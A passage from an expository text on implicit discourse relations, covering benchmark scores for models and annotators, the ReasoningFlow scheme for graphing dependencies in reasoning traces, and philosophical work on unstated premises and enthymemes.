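| Explicit and implicit, corpora in the Penn style in several languages | 17 | GPT-5-mini, 47% | 79% | Li and Carenini |

With 14 labels, the best trained system matched the treebank's label 68% of the time, compared with the 55% to 64% agreement estimated above for two experts. These figures don't show that the system is better than an expert at recovering relations, because the expert estimates come from other texts and other label sets. The same project also produced both the system's training labels and the test labels, so the system could learn that project's labeling habits.

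The prompted models fall well short of both. Expansion makes up roughly half of the implicit relations in the first test, so a program that always answered "expansion" would have done about as well as ChatGPT. Yung and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on the two-step method that works for crowdworkers, in which it had to supply a connective and then choose from a short list. Its accuracy fell from 37% to 16%.

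GPT-5-mini, released in 2025, is newer than ChatGPT and the GPT-4 of December 2023, but it still chose the annotators' label less than half the time, even on a test that included explicit relations. Longer reasoning raised its score from 43% to 47%. Part of the gap may come from Li and Carenini's prompt, which listed the 17 labels without defining them, whereas annotators work from a manual. Definitions don't seem to be enough, though. The prompt in *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) briefly defined each label, and the full GPT-5 still got only 45.8% on English text. Adding worked examples lowered its score to 40.2%.

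One of GPT-5's most common errors, made 222 times, was labeling a causal relation as an "explanation", the class for reasons and justifications. Bu and colleagues conclude that the model can identify where "because" would fit but often confuses causes with reasons for believing something. A checker that made this mistake would raise the wrong objection, as in the earlier example of the fever and the infection. Annotators also find this distinction hard, so some of these errors may be defensible.

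Costa and Kosseim compared models' predictions with the full distribution of crowdworkers' choices instead of assuming that each item has one right answer. Their distance measure is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. At the middle level of labels in English, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.559, which is about the distance between an even split over two relations and complete certainty about one of them. A far smaller trained model was closer to the crowd's answers, but its average distance was still 0.478.

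Few studies report separate scores for explicit and implicit relations. Yung and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which ChatGPT scored above 60 out of 100 for most types of explicit relation, on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. For implicit relations, it chose the correct label from 11 options only 24.5% of the time. Bu and colleagues report newer results for English. GPT-5 scored about 47% at marking the explicit connectives in a sentence and between 21% and 24% at supplying a missing connective. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the second has more acceptable answers. For example, the expected connective between "The French then moved" and "to capture Mexico City" was "in order", but a reader might have written "so as".

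Bu and colleagues also had two people try 30 English examples of each task. These participants beat every model on every task. They did worst at supplying missing connectives, where their scores appear to reflect taste as well as skill. With only 30 examples, a score of about 60% could be off by 18 points in either direction, so the size of their lead is less certain than the fact that they led.

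The best results for trained systems come from DISRPT 2025, a competition that covered 38 collections in 16 languages. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system for classifying relations, which averaged 71.28% across the collections and scored 83.77% on the Penn treebank. These scores combine explicit and implicit relations. If half the Penn test relations were explicit and the system got 95% of those right, its accuracy on the implicit ones would be about 73%. The results by language also suggest that connectives help a great deal. The system scored 96.73% on the Thai treebank, where most relations are explicit, but only 59.39% on Nigerian Pidgin, where connectives are scarcer.

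Nobody appears to have published scores on these tests for the leading models of 2026. Those models are much stronger than GPT-5 on most other benchmarks, so they may have closed some of the gap. Until someone tests them, it would be unwise to replace hand labels for the unmarked relations in an explanation with a current model's labels.

### Why deleting connectives makes poor training data

Labeling implicit relations is expensive, whereas explicit relations contain a connective that helps identify the label. From the early 2000s, researchers therefore took sentences joined by a connective, deleted it, and trained systems to guess the relation from the remaining text. These systems did well on other examples made by deletion but poorly on sentences originally written without a connective.

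Systems trained on sentences whose connectives have been deleted do poorly on sentences that never had one. The usual explanation was that writers use connectives in different kinds of passage, as one would expect if they omit the easily guessed ones. In *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, Wei Liu, Stephen Wan and Michael Strube (2024) identified a further cause, which is that deleting the connective can change the relation. "The pump was off, but the pressure rose" presents the rise as surprising. Without "but", it reads as if the pressure rose because the pump was off. The training example is still labelled "concession", so the system learns to find concessions in sentences that no longer express them. They found evidence of this shift across whole collections. Their systems improved when they filtered out the most affected examples or trained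 the system to predict the connective along with the relation.

The same problem affects experiments on human readers. If an experimenter deletes a "but" and readers then take the second clause to be a result of the first, they may have read the altered text correctly. Their answer would then reflect the edit rather than a failure to recover the relation.

### Finding the link as well as naming it

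Most of these tests are easier than reading in one respect, because they give the system the two spans to relate. DISRPT also provides the direction of the relation, such as whether a cause comes before or after its result. When Ju and colleagues withheld the direction, accuracy fell by more than four points on 32 of the 38 collections. Someone reading an explanation has neither piece of information, and must work out which earlier statement a sentence depends on as well as how the two are related.

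One of Li and Carenini's tasks tests this on online chat among people playing a board game. For each new message, the model has to find the earlier message it responds to and name the relation. GPT-5-mini scored 66 out of 100 for finding the links and 39 for getting both the link and the relation right. The best trained system scored 78 and 61. People also find the relation harder than the link, since agreement between human annotators was lower for relations (a kappa of 0.58) than for links (0.72). These kappas can't be compared directly with the models' scores.

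Distance makes unmarked relations harder to recover. Across three collections of dialogue, GPT-5-mini's performance was fairly stable with 5 to 16 sentences of preceding context but dropped sharply beyond 17. Li and Carenini suggest that within the stable range the model relied largely on the nearest sentences. Explanations differ from chat in that a writer may restate an earlier point before using it, but a conclusion at the end of a long explanation can easily depend on a premise more than 17 sentences back.

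## The links in a long reasoning trace

In a reasoning trace, a step may depend on a premise from hundreds of sentences earlier, with abandoned attempts in between. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) devised a scheme for recording which earlier steps each step depends on, and how. They labelled 31 traces by hand and used language models to label 1,260 more, which contain about 247,700 steps.

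### Why schemes for news text do not fit

A reasoning trace is full of plans, doubts, checks and the false starts that edited prose rarely shows. Annotation schemes developed on newspaper articles have no good labels for these. For example, a trace might contain "The two sides don't match. I'll try substitution instead." An annotator for the Penn Discourse Treebank could insert "so" between these sentences and label the link a result, but then a change of plan would have the same label as a conclusion.

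The trees of Rhetorical Structure Theory join only neighbouring stretches of text, so they can't represent links that cross. Such links are common in reasoning traces because models return to earlier results after working on something else. Lee and colleagues estimate that they would have to delete about 42.6% of the links in their graphs to turn them into trees of this kind.

*ReasoningFlow* represents a reasoning trace as a *directed acyclic graph*. Each step, usually one sentence long, is a node, and each link is an arrow (or *edge*) from an earlier step to a later one. A step can have any number of arrows in and out. The annotator draws an arrow to a step from every earlier step that someone would need in order to judge it, and from no others. Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in a preview also called *ReasoningFlow*, specified that these earlier steps must include any that define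 the new step's symbols or contain what its pronouns refer to.

The scheme has eight types of step. Most are *Reasoning* (an inference or calculation), *Planning* (what to do next) or *Reflection* (a comment on earlier steps). The other five are *Fact*, *Restatement*, *Assumption*, *Example* and *Conclusion*. The user's question counts as *Context*. There are 14 types of link, in four groups:

| Group | Types of link | What the link records |
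|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | which premise, plan or earlier statement a step comes from |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | what prompted a plan, check or change of approach |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | which step a comment is about, and whether it approves |
| Validate | support, attack | whether a later step agrees with an earlier one or contradicts it |

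The "infer" type covers relations that Rhetorical Structure Theory separates, such as cause, condition and explanation. Lee and colleagues merged them partly because a checker would test the inference the same way whichever label it had. That reasoning seems right for mathematics but is less convincing for ordinary explanations, where evidence and causes need different checks.

### A short trace as a graph

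Here is an invented trace, with the labels that the scheme's definitions suggest:

| Step | Text | Type | Links from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:15. How long does the journey take? | Context | |
| 1 | Let me count back from 12:40. | Planning | 0 (proceed) |
| 2 | From 9:40 to 12:40 is three hours. | Reasoning | 0 (infer), 1 (execute) |
| 3 | 12:15 is 35 minutes before 12:40. | Reasoning | 0 (infer), 1 (execute) |
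| 4 | Wait, let me check that. | Planning | 3 (verify) |
| 5 | From 12:15 to 12:40 is 25 minutes. | Reasoning | 0 (infer), 3 (attack), 4 (execute) |
| 6 | So the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. | Conclusion | 2 (infer), 5 (infer) |
| 7 | That seems right. | Reflection | 6 (positive) |

The seven steps after the question have 12 links between them. The link from step 1 to step 3 crosses the link from step 2 to step 6, so no tree could contain both.

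Step 3 is wrong, but the answer doesn't depend on it. A reader who follows the "infer" links backwards from step 6 reaches steps 2 and 5 and then the question, and needs to check only four of the 12 links. The "attack" link from step 3 to step 5 shows that step 5 corrects step 3, so it doesn't make step 3 a premise.

### How well annotators agree on the graph

Four of the paper's authors labelled the 31 traces, two working independently on each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for the types of step and 0.92 for the links, including their types. Alpha corrects for chance and is interpreted much like kappa. The figure for links covers 122,630 pairs of steps, most of them unlinked, but because of the correction for chance, agreement on unlinked pairs raises it only slightly.

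Both figures are far above the 0.47 and 0.58 for experts labelling implicit relations in ordinary text. The material probably explains part of the gap, since a calculation reuses numbers and symbols from the steps it depends on, and phrases like "let me check that" mark a step as a check. The labelling scheme also helps, because it has one broad "infer" label in place of several that annotators tend to confuse, and it allows only certain types of link to each type of step.

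The annotators also had advantages that other readers lack. They had designed the scheme, and one of them had already divided every trace into steps, so they couldn't disagree about where a step began. All 31 traces were about mathematics, physics or chemistry, and they were short, at about 68 steps each. The results show that a few specialists can apply the scheme consistently to short technical traces, but not that an ordinary reader would find the same links in a long trace or in an argument about policy.

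Agreement can be much lower when the question is broader. For *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators classified whole traces from two related models as formal reasoning, everyday reasoning, mixed or undetermined. Kappa was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the non-reasoning one, rising to 0.48 and 0.19 after relabelling. Identifying which steps a calculation uses seems easier than classifying the kind of reasoning in a whole trace.

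Software is much worse than the authors at finding the links. The best model that Lee and colleagues tried, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an *F1 score* of 0.646 for links on the hand-labelled traces. F1 combines the share of the model's links that the human labellers also drew with the share of the labellers' links that the model found. If the two shares were equal, the model would have missed or mislabelled about 35% of the labellers' links, and about 35% of its own links would not match theirs.

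The paper also reports an F1 of 0.869, but this comes from an easier test in which one person reviewed and corrected 30 machine-labelled traces. Someone editing a graph tends to leave any link that looks acceptable, even one they wouldn't have drawn themselves. They can also easily overlook a missing link, because nothing marks its absence and a trace of 456 steps has more than 100,000 pairs to consider. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that labelling from scratch would probably give lower agreement. The F1 of 0.646 is therefore a better guide to the quality of the automatic graphs.

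It may even be too generous for the longest traces. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly failed to return labels for 289 of the 1,260 traces, so the team used the weaker Gemini 3 Flash for those. This second run used 1.7 times as much input text as the first on less than a quarter as many traces, which suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed mostly on long traces.

### How many links a reader would have to check

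QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote the longest traces. Its solutions to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, averaged 455.6 steps. Across the models and tasks in the study, steps had an average of 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links, so a typical QwQ solution to an AIME problem would have about 590 to 910 links.

If a reader needs 30 seconds per link to find the earlier step and decide whether it supports the later one, checking every link would take between five and seven and a half hours. The 30 seconds is an assumption, but even at ten seconds per link, the check would take about two hours. Students who sit the examination get three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each, so a good student could solve the problem in much less time than a reader would need to check one trace.

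Even reading the 456-step trace once would take about 50 minutes at 240 words a minute. The hand-labelled traces in the 2025 preview had about 35 tokens per step, so 456 steps make about 16,000 tokens, or perhaps 12,000 words.

A reader could skip the many links that are not inferences. In the preview, 41.0% of links ran from a premise to a conclusion. If that share holds for QwQ's longer traces, 240 to 370 inferences remain, which would take two to three hours to check at 30 seconds each. This count omits some inferences, because the instructions for the automatic labelling keep a sentence in one piece when its reason follows its conclusion. For example, "The valve is faulty, since it leaks" contains an inference, but the graph has no link for it.

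Short texts take much less work to check. Qwen2.5-32B, a model without special training for long reasoning, averaged 29.2 steps when it argued for or against a debating motion. That makes roughly 40 to 60 links, which a reader could check in 20 to 30 minutes if the subject mattered enough.

### What became of the wrong steps

Lee and colleagues next asked whether errors in a trace affect its answer. They used AIME problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. An automated judge, Gemini 3 Flash, assessed each Reasoning step, seeing only the preceding steps within two links of it. The researchers then used the graph to check whether each faulty step was used to reach a conclusion.

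Across three reasoning models, 79.6% of the errors did not connect to the final answer, 6.0% contributed to a correct answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. These figures match the unweighted average of six results, one for each model on each set of questions, so the 61 errors that gpt-oss-120B made on AIME count as much as the 3,398 that QwQ made on GPQA. Pooling all the errors gives about 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%.

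Someone who checks every step will therefore spend much of the time on errors that don't matter to the argument. QwQ made 123 errors in its 30 AIME traces, about four per trace, and only 25 of them contributed to an answer. A reader who rejected a solution after finding any error would often reject a sound one. False alarms make this worse. If half of the 456 steps are inferences, a reader with the hit and false-alarm rates assumed earlier (80% and 10%) would flag about three real errors and 22 sound inferences per trace.

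Working back from the conclusion avoids most of this. The reader skips the abandoned attempts, and any error they find is a flaw in the argument for the answer. They can also find errors behind a correct answer, which they would miss by comparing only the answers. How much checking this saves depends on how much of the trace supports the conclusion. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, give a rough indication from three small open models. They calculated that 49.0% of the steps on GPQA were inefficient, because the model could have left them out or ordered the reasoning better. The figure was 72.6% for the longest third of traces. However, a language model decided which steps were removable, and another identified the links between steps.

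A reader who works back through a trace will skip a premise if they overlook a link. If an automatic graph misses a link, an error that the answer relies on can look unused. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 of the supposedly unused errors and found that three looked unused because of a missing link. Most of the others belonged to an approach that the model abandoned, a step that it corrected or an assumption that it rejected. With a sample of 30, the true rate of missing links could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, so between 58% and 78% of all errors would really be unused, which is still a majority.

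The split among the remaining errors is less certain. When the team relabelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with GPT-5.1, the unused share rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The 14.4% figure could easily change with a different annotator.

The error labels are uncertain as well. People reviewed 153 steps that the judge had marked wrong. They agreed with the judge on 61.4% and partly agreed on another 19.0%. The remaining 19.6% were false alarms, so some of the errors that "fed a correct answer" may have been sound steps. Nobody reviewed the steps that the judge had passed, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

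Errors mattered more in some traces from models without special training for long reasoning. On AIME, 62.7% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors led to a wrong answer. Its traces are shorter and contain fewer abandoned attempts, where an error would be harmless. An explanation written for a user is also short and usually contains no abandoned attempts, so four in five of its errors may not be harmless.

The model's comments on its own steps give a reader some help. The judge considered 78.1% of steps correct when the reasoning model had approved of them, 66.2% when it had expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it had rejected them. Neither approval nor rejection is therefore strong evidence about a step. The model's corrections are more useful. When it explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct statements rose from 64% to 84%. A reader who sees "wait" should look for the corrected version before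 objecting to the original.

The shape of the graph is a poor guide to which steps are wrong. Banfi and colleagues trained a program to classify steps using only the pattern of links between them. It identified 66.5% of the redundant steps but only about 7% to 8% of those with full or partial errors. A wrong sum can have the same place in the graph as a correct one, so someone has to read the step to find the error.

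### Which models researchers have studied

Lee and colleagues tested three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B) and two ordinary ones (Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3). All five have downloadable weights and date from 2025 or earlier. The reasoning models' traces had similar structures, and Lee and colleagues expect the same of other reasoning models. Structure varied more by subject than by model, with long chains of inference in mathematics and lists of separate arguments on debating motions. Findings from AIME may therefore apply better to another model's mathematics than to the same model's advice on policy.

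Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, graphed the reasoning of three newer open models, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. Because the models solved logic puzzles such as Sudoku, a program could test many of their claims against the puzzle without an automated judge, but a language model still supplied the links between claims. In longer traces, a larger share of the graph was devoted to checking results that the model already had. Traces whose reasoning concentrated on the solution tended to contain more correct claims and to have their first mistake later.

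Other schemes use larger units. *ReJump* (2025) arranges a trace as a tree and records moves such as derivation, verification and backtracking, and *ReasoningLens* (2026) groups steps into a coarse tree that a person can browse. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) links each step to earlier "parent" steps, then merges any unbranched run of steps into one. These structures are easier to read, but a checker has to expand the merged runs because they can contain bad inferences.

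Evidence on closed models is thinner, since their developers usually withhold the raw traces. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) graphed the visible reasoning of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120B on scientific tasks. In 68% of the traces, the model obtained a result and carried on without using it. Unlike the unused errors in ReasoningFlow, these missing links are faults, because the evidence should have affected the conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the graphs, including those of its own traces.

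*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a more recent closed model, often leaves out elementary steps that other models spell out. A graph of such a text would have fewer links to check, but readers would have to fill in more of the steps themselves.

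## When an unstated premise hides an unsupported inference

Writers expect readers to fill in the obvious steps, and readers usually can. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, advised speakers to leave out familiar facts because audiences find long arguments hard to follow. To show that Dorieus has won a contest whose prize is a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games. Everybody knows that the prize there is a crown, so "the hearer adds it himself".

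Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an *enthymeme*. Nearly all arguments outside logic textbooks have such a gap. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, David Hitchcock reports that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of the arguments he sampled from scholarly books and 7.7% of those from calls to radio shows. A logical gap alone is therefore not a warning sign. The premise that fills it may also allow exceptions, like Toulmin's warrants. Walton and Macagno (2009) describe a minority reading of Aristotle in which enthymemes rest on generalisations that allow exceptions.

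### How to reconstruct the missing premise

Hitchcock's method has three steps, shown here for Dorieus and for the last step of the whale explanation:

| Step | Dorieus | Whales |
|---|---|---|
| Join the reason and the conclusion with "if" | If Dorieus has won at the Olympics, Dorieus has won a crowned contest. | If whales come to the surface to breathe, whales are mammals. |
| Replace the term they share with a variable | If x has won at the Olympics, x has won a crowned contest. | If x come to the surface to breathe, x are mammals. |
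| Reword the result | Everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest. | Animals that come to the surface to breathe are mammals. |

He calls the last row a *covering generalisation* because it covers every argument of the same form. It states the warrant, and once the whale warrant is written out, readers can see that turtles are a counterexample.

The method doesn't always give a single answer, because some arguments repeat several terms and the critic has to decide which to generalise and how widely. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which already is. If the unstated premise covers everything, someone can object that going without a seat belt should be legal too, because it is no more dangerous than hang-gliding, which is legal. It seems fairer to read the argument as being only about recreational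 drugs. Hitchcock's rule is to choose the most general premise that is plausible in the context.

Sometimes the context supplies the unstated premise. Hitchcock describes two people in a rented car, one of whom said that the sign for Chicago pointed right, so they should turn right. This would be poor advice for drivers in general, but both people knew where they were and that they wanted the motorway to Detroit airport. A model's answer can also depend on premises supplied by the user's question. Someone who later reads the answer in a report, without the question, may be unable to work out what those premises were.

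### Why closing the gap proves nothing

A critic can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if the reason is true, then the conclusion is true", which logicians call the argument's *associated conditional*. Trudy Govier (1987), in a chapter also called *The Problem of Missing Premises*, objects that this works for good and bad arguments alike. If critics repair every argument before they judge it, they will never find a bad inference, only doubtful premises. The new premise is also as hard to assess as the original inference.

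An unstated premise hides an unsupported inference more easily when the answer is correct, because the premise is then true. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Whales are mammals, so "if whales come to the surface to breathe, whales are mammals" is true. Adding this conditional makes the whale explanation a valid argument with only true premises, but the argument still doesn't show why whales are mammals. If the answer had been wrong, the conditional would have been false, but a reader could have discovered this only by already knowing that the answer was wrong.

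A covering generalisation avoids this problem because a reader can test it on other cases, but it may commit writers to more than they said. Govier discusses a passage by Garrett Hardin, who suggested that if it would be acceptable to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, it would be acceptable after whatever number of children would control the population. The associated conditional merely repeats this. A broader premise, that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a milder one that matters to society, is easy to refute, but Hardin might never have accepted it. Refuting it gives Hardin's defenders a reason to produce a better premise, but it doesn't show that no acceptable one exists.

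*Hidden* (2010), a conference paper on argumentation, defends keeping the bare conditional in a reconstruction. Suppose someone argues that a claim is true because a certain expert made it. The general premise is about the expert's authority. A critic who replies that another expert says the opposite need not deny the first expert's authority, or that the first expert made the claim. The critic is disputing the inference from the premises to the conclusion, and the conditional states that inference explicitly. That seems a fair reason to write the conditional down, but not to count the argument as repaired.

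Hitchcock came to think that most of these arguments have no missing premise. When people reason to themselves, they aren't aware of leaving anything out, and they have no audience to fill it in. In his view, the covering generalisation is a licence to draw the conclusion, and the critic should ask whether an acceptable licence exists. The generalisation has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones, and not for a trivial reason. "Every sea animal with wheels is a mammal" has no counterexamples, but only because no sea animal has wheels. His approach suits model-written text because the critic can assess the step without deciding whether the model had an unspoken premise in mind.

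### Telling economy from omission

Leaving out a premise is harmless if the intended readers can work out roughly what it is and have good reason to accept it without first accepting the conclusion. Otherwise, it leaves a gap in the argument. The Dorieus argument easily meets both conditions because Aristotle's audience knew what the Olympic prize was, independently of anything about Dorieus.

The marijuana argument does not pass, at least for a general audience. Most readers can identify the unstated premise, that any recreational drug no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal, but they disagree about it. Someone may think alcohol does enough harm already and a second legal drug would add to it. Readers who like the conclusion will probably supply the premise without noticing that they have taken a side. The premise may still be right, and the writer could repair the explanation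 by stating and defending it.

Valentino and colleagues give an example from the QASC collection in which the unstated premise is false. The question is which group of animals chordates belong to, and the answer key gives vertebrates. The explanation is that chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system. The conclusion follows only if vertebrates alone have such a system, but earthworms also have one. The answer is wrong too, because vertebrates are a group within the chordates and some chordates have no backbone. A reader who trusted the explanation would accept both the wrong answer and the unstated premise.

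However, a premise being true isn't enough to justify leaving it out. A question in the WorldTree collection asks what would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. The explanation includes the facts that protecting something means preventing harm, that fire harms trees, that thickness is a measure of how thick an object is, and that a tree is a living thing. It doesn't include the fact that thick bark protects a tree from heat. Most adults will supply that fact without thinking, but a pupil who doesn't yet know it can't safely do so, and for that pupil the explanation is missing a step.

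A charitable reader can also repair an argument too much. Someone could make the whale premise true by narrowing it to sea animals that come up to breathe *and feed their young on milk*, but all the support for the conclusion would then come from the detail about milk, which the explanation never mentions. Govier warns that a strengthened argument may be clear and convincing without being an accurate version of the original. How much to add depends on the reader's purpose. A reader checking whether whales are mammals may bring in any evidence, but one checking whether the model's reasons support its answer has to stay close to the text and allow for the possibility that the argument has no missing premise and is simply bad.

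### Why some warrants must stay unstated

No writer can put every warrant on the page. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, showed why in 1895. Achilles has two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

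The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must then be true. Achilles asks him to accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true, and writes this down as C. The Tortoise accepts C too, but asks why he must accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, so the Tortoise has him write that down as D. Months later they are still adding steps, and the notebook contains a thousand and one.

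Carroll's piece appeared in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal. Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* reports that it received no replies in his lifetime, but that philosophers of logic now consider it a classic. Govier draws the lesson that a reasoner must at some point use a rule instead of stating it, or nobody could infer anything. *The paradoxical associated conditional of enthymemes* (Plumer, 2000) applies this to unstated premises. A critic who adds the associated conditional as a missing premise has equally good grounds to add a second conditional that contains the first, then a third, and so on.

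The regress justifies leaving out only the rule that leads from premises to conclusion, not a premise such as "Sea animals that come up to breathe are mammals." That premise is a claim about animals, which a writer can state in a line and a reader can test. The Tortoise would refuse the conclusion even with that premise stated, as he would refuse any conclusion.

Even a short argument can need several added premises to become valid. Govier examines a passage about how common sense has changed since Voltaire's time, which contains only two inferences. She adds five premises to make them valid and suspects that even these may not be enough. A writer has to stop adding premises somewhere, and it is sensible to stop once the intended readers can accept the step for good reasons. Beginners need more premises than experts do, so a text that is complete for an expert can have many gaps for a beginner.

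### The argument that implicit links hide bad inferences

Readers have to supply much of a long explanation themselves, and one can argue from this that they will accept things they shouldn't:

1. Long explanations leave many relations unmarked.
2. Readers supply a relation that makes the text coherent.
3. Supplying a relation is not the same as testing its warrant.
4. Some of the warrants are false or have nothing to support them.

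So readers of long explanations will accept some inferences that nothing supports.

The claim about unmarked relations is plausible, since newspaper writers omit the connective in about two-thirds of the relations between sentences, although nobody has published a count for models' explanations. It's less clear that the missing connectives are the problem. "Therefore, whales are mammals" leaves the warrant just as unstated as "Whales are mammals" does. One explanation in the e-SNLI collection says that if a man leans over a pickup truck, this "implies that he is touching it". The word "implies" makes the relation explicit, and the argument is valid with this sentence as a premise, but the premise is false because people can lean over a truck without touching it. A connective helps readers notice an inference, which they must do before they can test it, but it doesn't state the warrant. The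 argument is stronger if it is about unstated warrants, whether or not a connective marks the inference.

Readers don't always supply an inference. Someone who takes "Whales are mammals" as one more fact has not accepted a bad warrant. The experiment on sentences about firing an employee showed that readers do infer reasons that no connective marks, but it used single sentences with an obvious reason. Late in a long explanation, tired readers may supply nothing and simply believe the conclusion because it is stated. They would avoid the false rule about sea animals without having checked anything.

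Supplying an unstated relation between claims is different from checking whether it is justified, since a reader can understand exactly what a writer infers and still reject it. But an informed reader may do both at once. A marine biologist will probably think of turtles as a counterexample before finishing the sentence. This is a serious objection when experts read about their own subject. It has less force when people ask a model to explain something because they don't know it. A long explanation can also easily stray outside an expert's field.

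Most unstated premises may well be harmless. According to Lander University's notes on logic, the missing statement is usually evident to the reader, and a writer who included it might seem to be stating the obvious. But in a long chain of inferences, one bad inference can leave the conclusion unsupported. If a conclusion depends on 20 inferences, each with an independent 98% chance of having an acceptable warrant, all 20 warrants will be acceptable only about two-thirds of the time. Checking is also harder when most gaps are harmless, because readers who keep finding nothing wrong have less and less reason to examine the next gap.

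The argument itself depends on an unstated premise, that readers accept at least some of the bad warrants. Supplying a relation is different from testing it, but readers may do both. The premise is a claim about how people read, so it needs evidence from experiments on readers.

### Incomplete explanations and wrong ones

The study by Valentino and colleagues gives some idea of how often the unstated warrant is a bad one. For a multiple-choice question, they put the correct answer into the question to form a conclusion, and treated the explanation and any background in the question as premises. The 57.66% of explanations that failed the test of validity had very different faults, and the mix varies between the collections:

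| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12.24% | 17.65% | 31.37% |
| Valid, some premises redundant | 26.53% | 7.84% | 31.37% |
| Missing a plausible premise | 38.78% | 21.57% | 17.65% |
| Logical error | 6.12% | 17.65% | 9.80% |
| No discernible argument | 16.33% | 35.29% | 9.80% |

Most of the invalid explanations in WorldTree were only incomplete. Valentino and colleagues think this is because people take everyday knowledge for granted and because WorldTree's questions need more complex reasoning. Most of the invalid explanations in QASC had more serious flaws. QASC limited each explanation to two facts, so an author who needed a third could not add it.

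The percentages fit samples of about 50 explanations from each collection, not the 100 that the team reports. A little under a third of the roughly 150 explanations had a logical error or no discernible argument, and with a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 39%. The paper's text gives QASC's invalid share as 62.74%, but the figures in its table add up to 74.51%. The lower figure looks like a slip, because it is e-SNLI's share of *valid* explanations.

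Whether an explanation is incomplete or wrong is a matter of judgement. Valentino and colleagues give the chordate explanation as an example of a logical error because it reverses "vertebrates have closed circulation" into "animals with closed circulation are vertebrates". But one could equally say that it is missing a premise, and that the premise is false. Some premise will close any gap, so an explanation is classed as "missing a plausible premise" when the annotators find that premise reasonable. This is close to the distinction between economy and omission, but the annotators were specialists and asked only whether the premise was reasonable, not whether the intended reader would know it. For schoolchildren, some of the 38.78% of WorldTree explanations in this class may be omissions.

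The validity test also does not check whether the stated premises are true, so the share of valid explanations does not measure how many give good reasons.

### What filling the gaps changes

*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies omissions in the worked solutions that developers use to train models in mathematics. It defines a *thought leap* as a move between neighbouring steps that is not both sufficiently detailed and logically sound. For instance, a solution about repeated totals on two eight-sided dice might use the number 15 without saying that the possible totals run from 2 to 16. Filling a leap means inserting steps until every move meets both conditions.

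Nobody can compute V directly, and Carroll's Tortoise would say that it is never true. The researchers instead took detailed solutions, each with at least six steps, and treated them as complete. They deleted one to three steps from most solutions, always keeping the final step, and left about a fifth of the solutions intact. A "leap" in their data is therefore any place where they deleted a step, whether or not a reader would notice its absence.

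CoT-Bridge is a small model trained on 588,000 of these examples to find the gaps and write the missing steps. On 10,000 held-out examples it had a precision of 78.02% and a recall of 78.37%, compared with about 34% on each for a general model ten times its size. These scores may understate its performance. A rival method that proposed a step at every position should have found every gap, but its recall was only 79.64%, probably because solutions without gaps, a fifth of the total, scored zero. However, the test used the same kind of gap as the training data, which is easier to find than a step that a human or a model left out while writing.

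Missing steps greatly reduced accuracy in a preliminary experiment, in which the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on solutions to school mathematics problems. After 200 training steps, the model solved 67.63% of the test problems when trained on complete solutions, 62.77% when one step was deleted from each solution where possible, and 39.8% when three were deleted. The deleted steps weren't concealing bad inferences, but the model still did worse without them. This fits the idea that an omission an expert would find harmless can defeat a beginner. However, a model in training is a poor stand-in for a person, who can stop and work out the missing step.

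Filling the gaps in two existing collections raised average accuracy over six mathematics tests by between 1.35 and 5.87 points, depending on the model and the collection. Inserting steps at random positions helped less. It raised accuracy by 1.82 points in one comparison and 0.64 in another, where filling the gaps raised it by 3.36 and 3.39. The benefit thus came partly from having more text and partly from putting it in the right place. Similarly, *Explanations explained* (Zaninello, Dessi and colleagues, 2025) found that when models receive explanations as input, the most helpful ones tended to supply more unstated knowledge.

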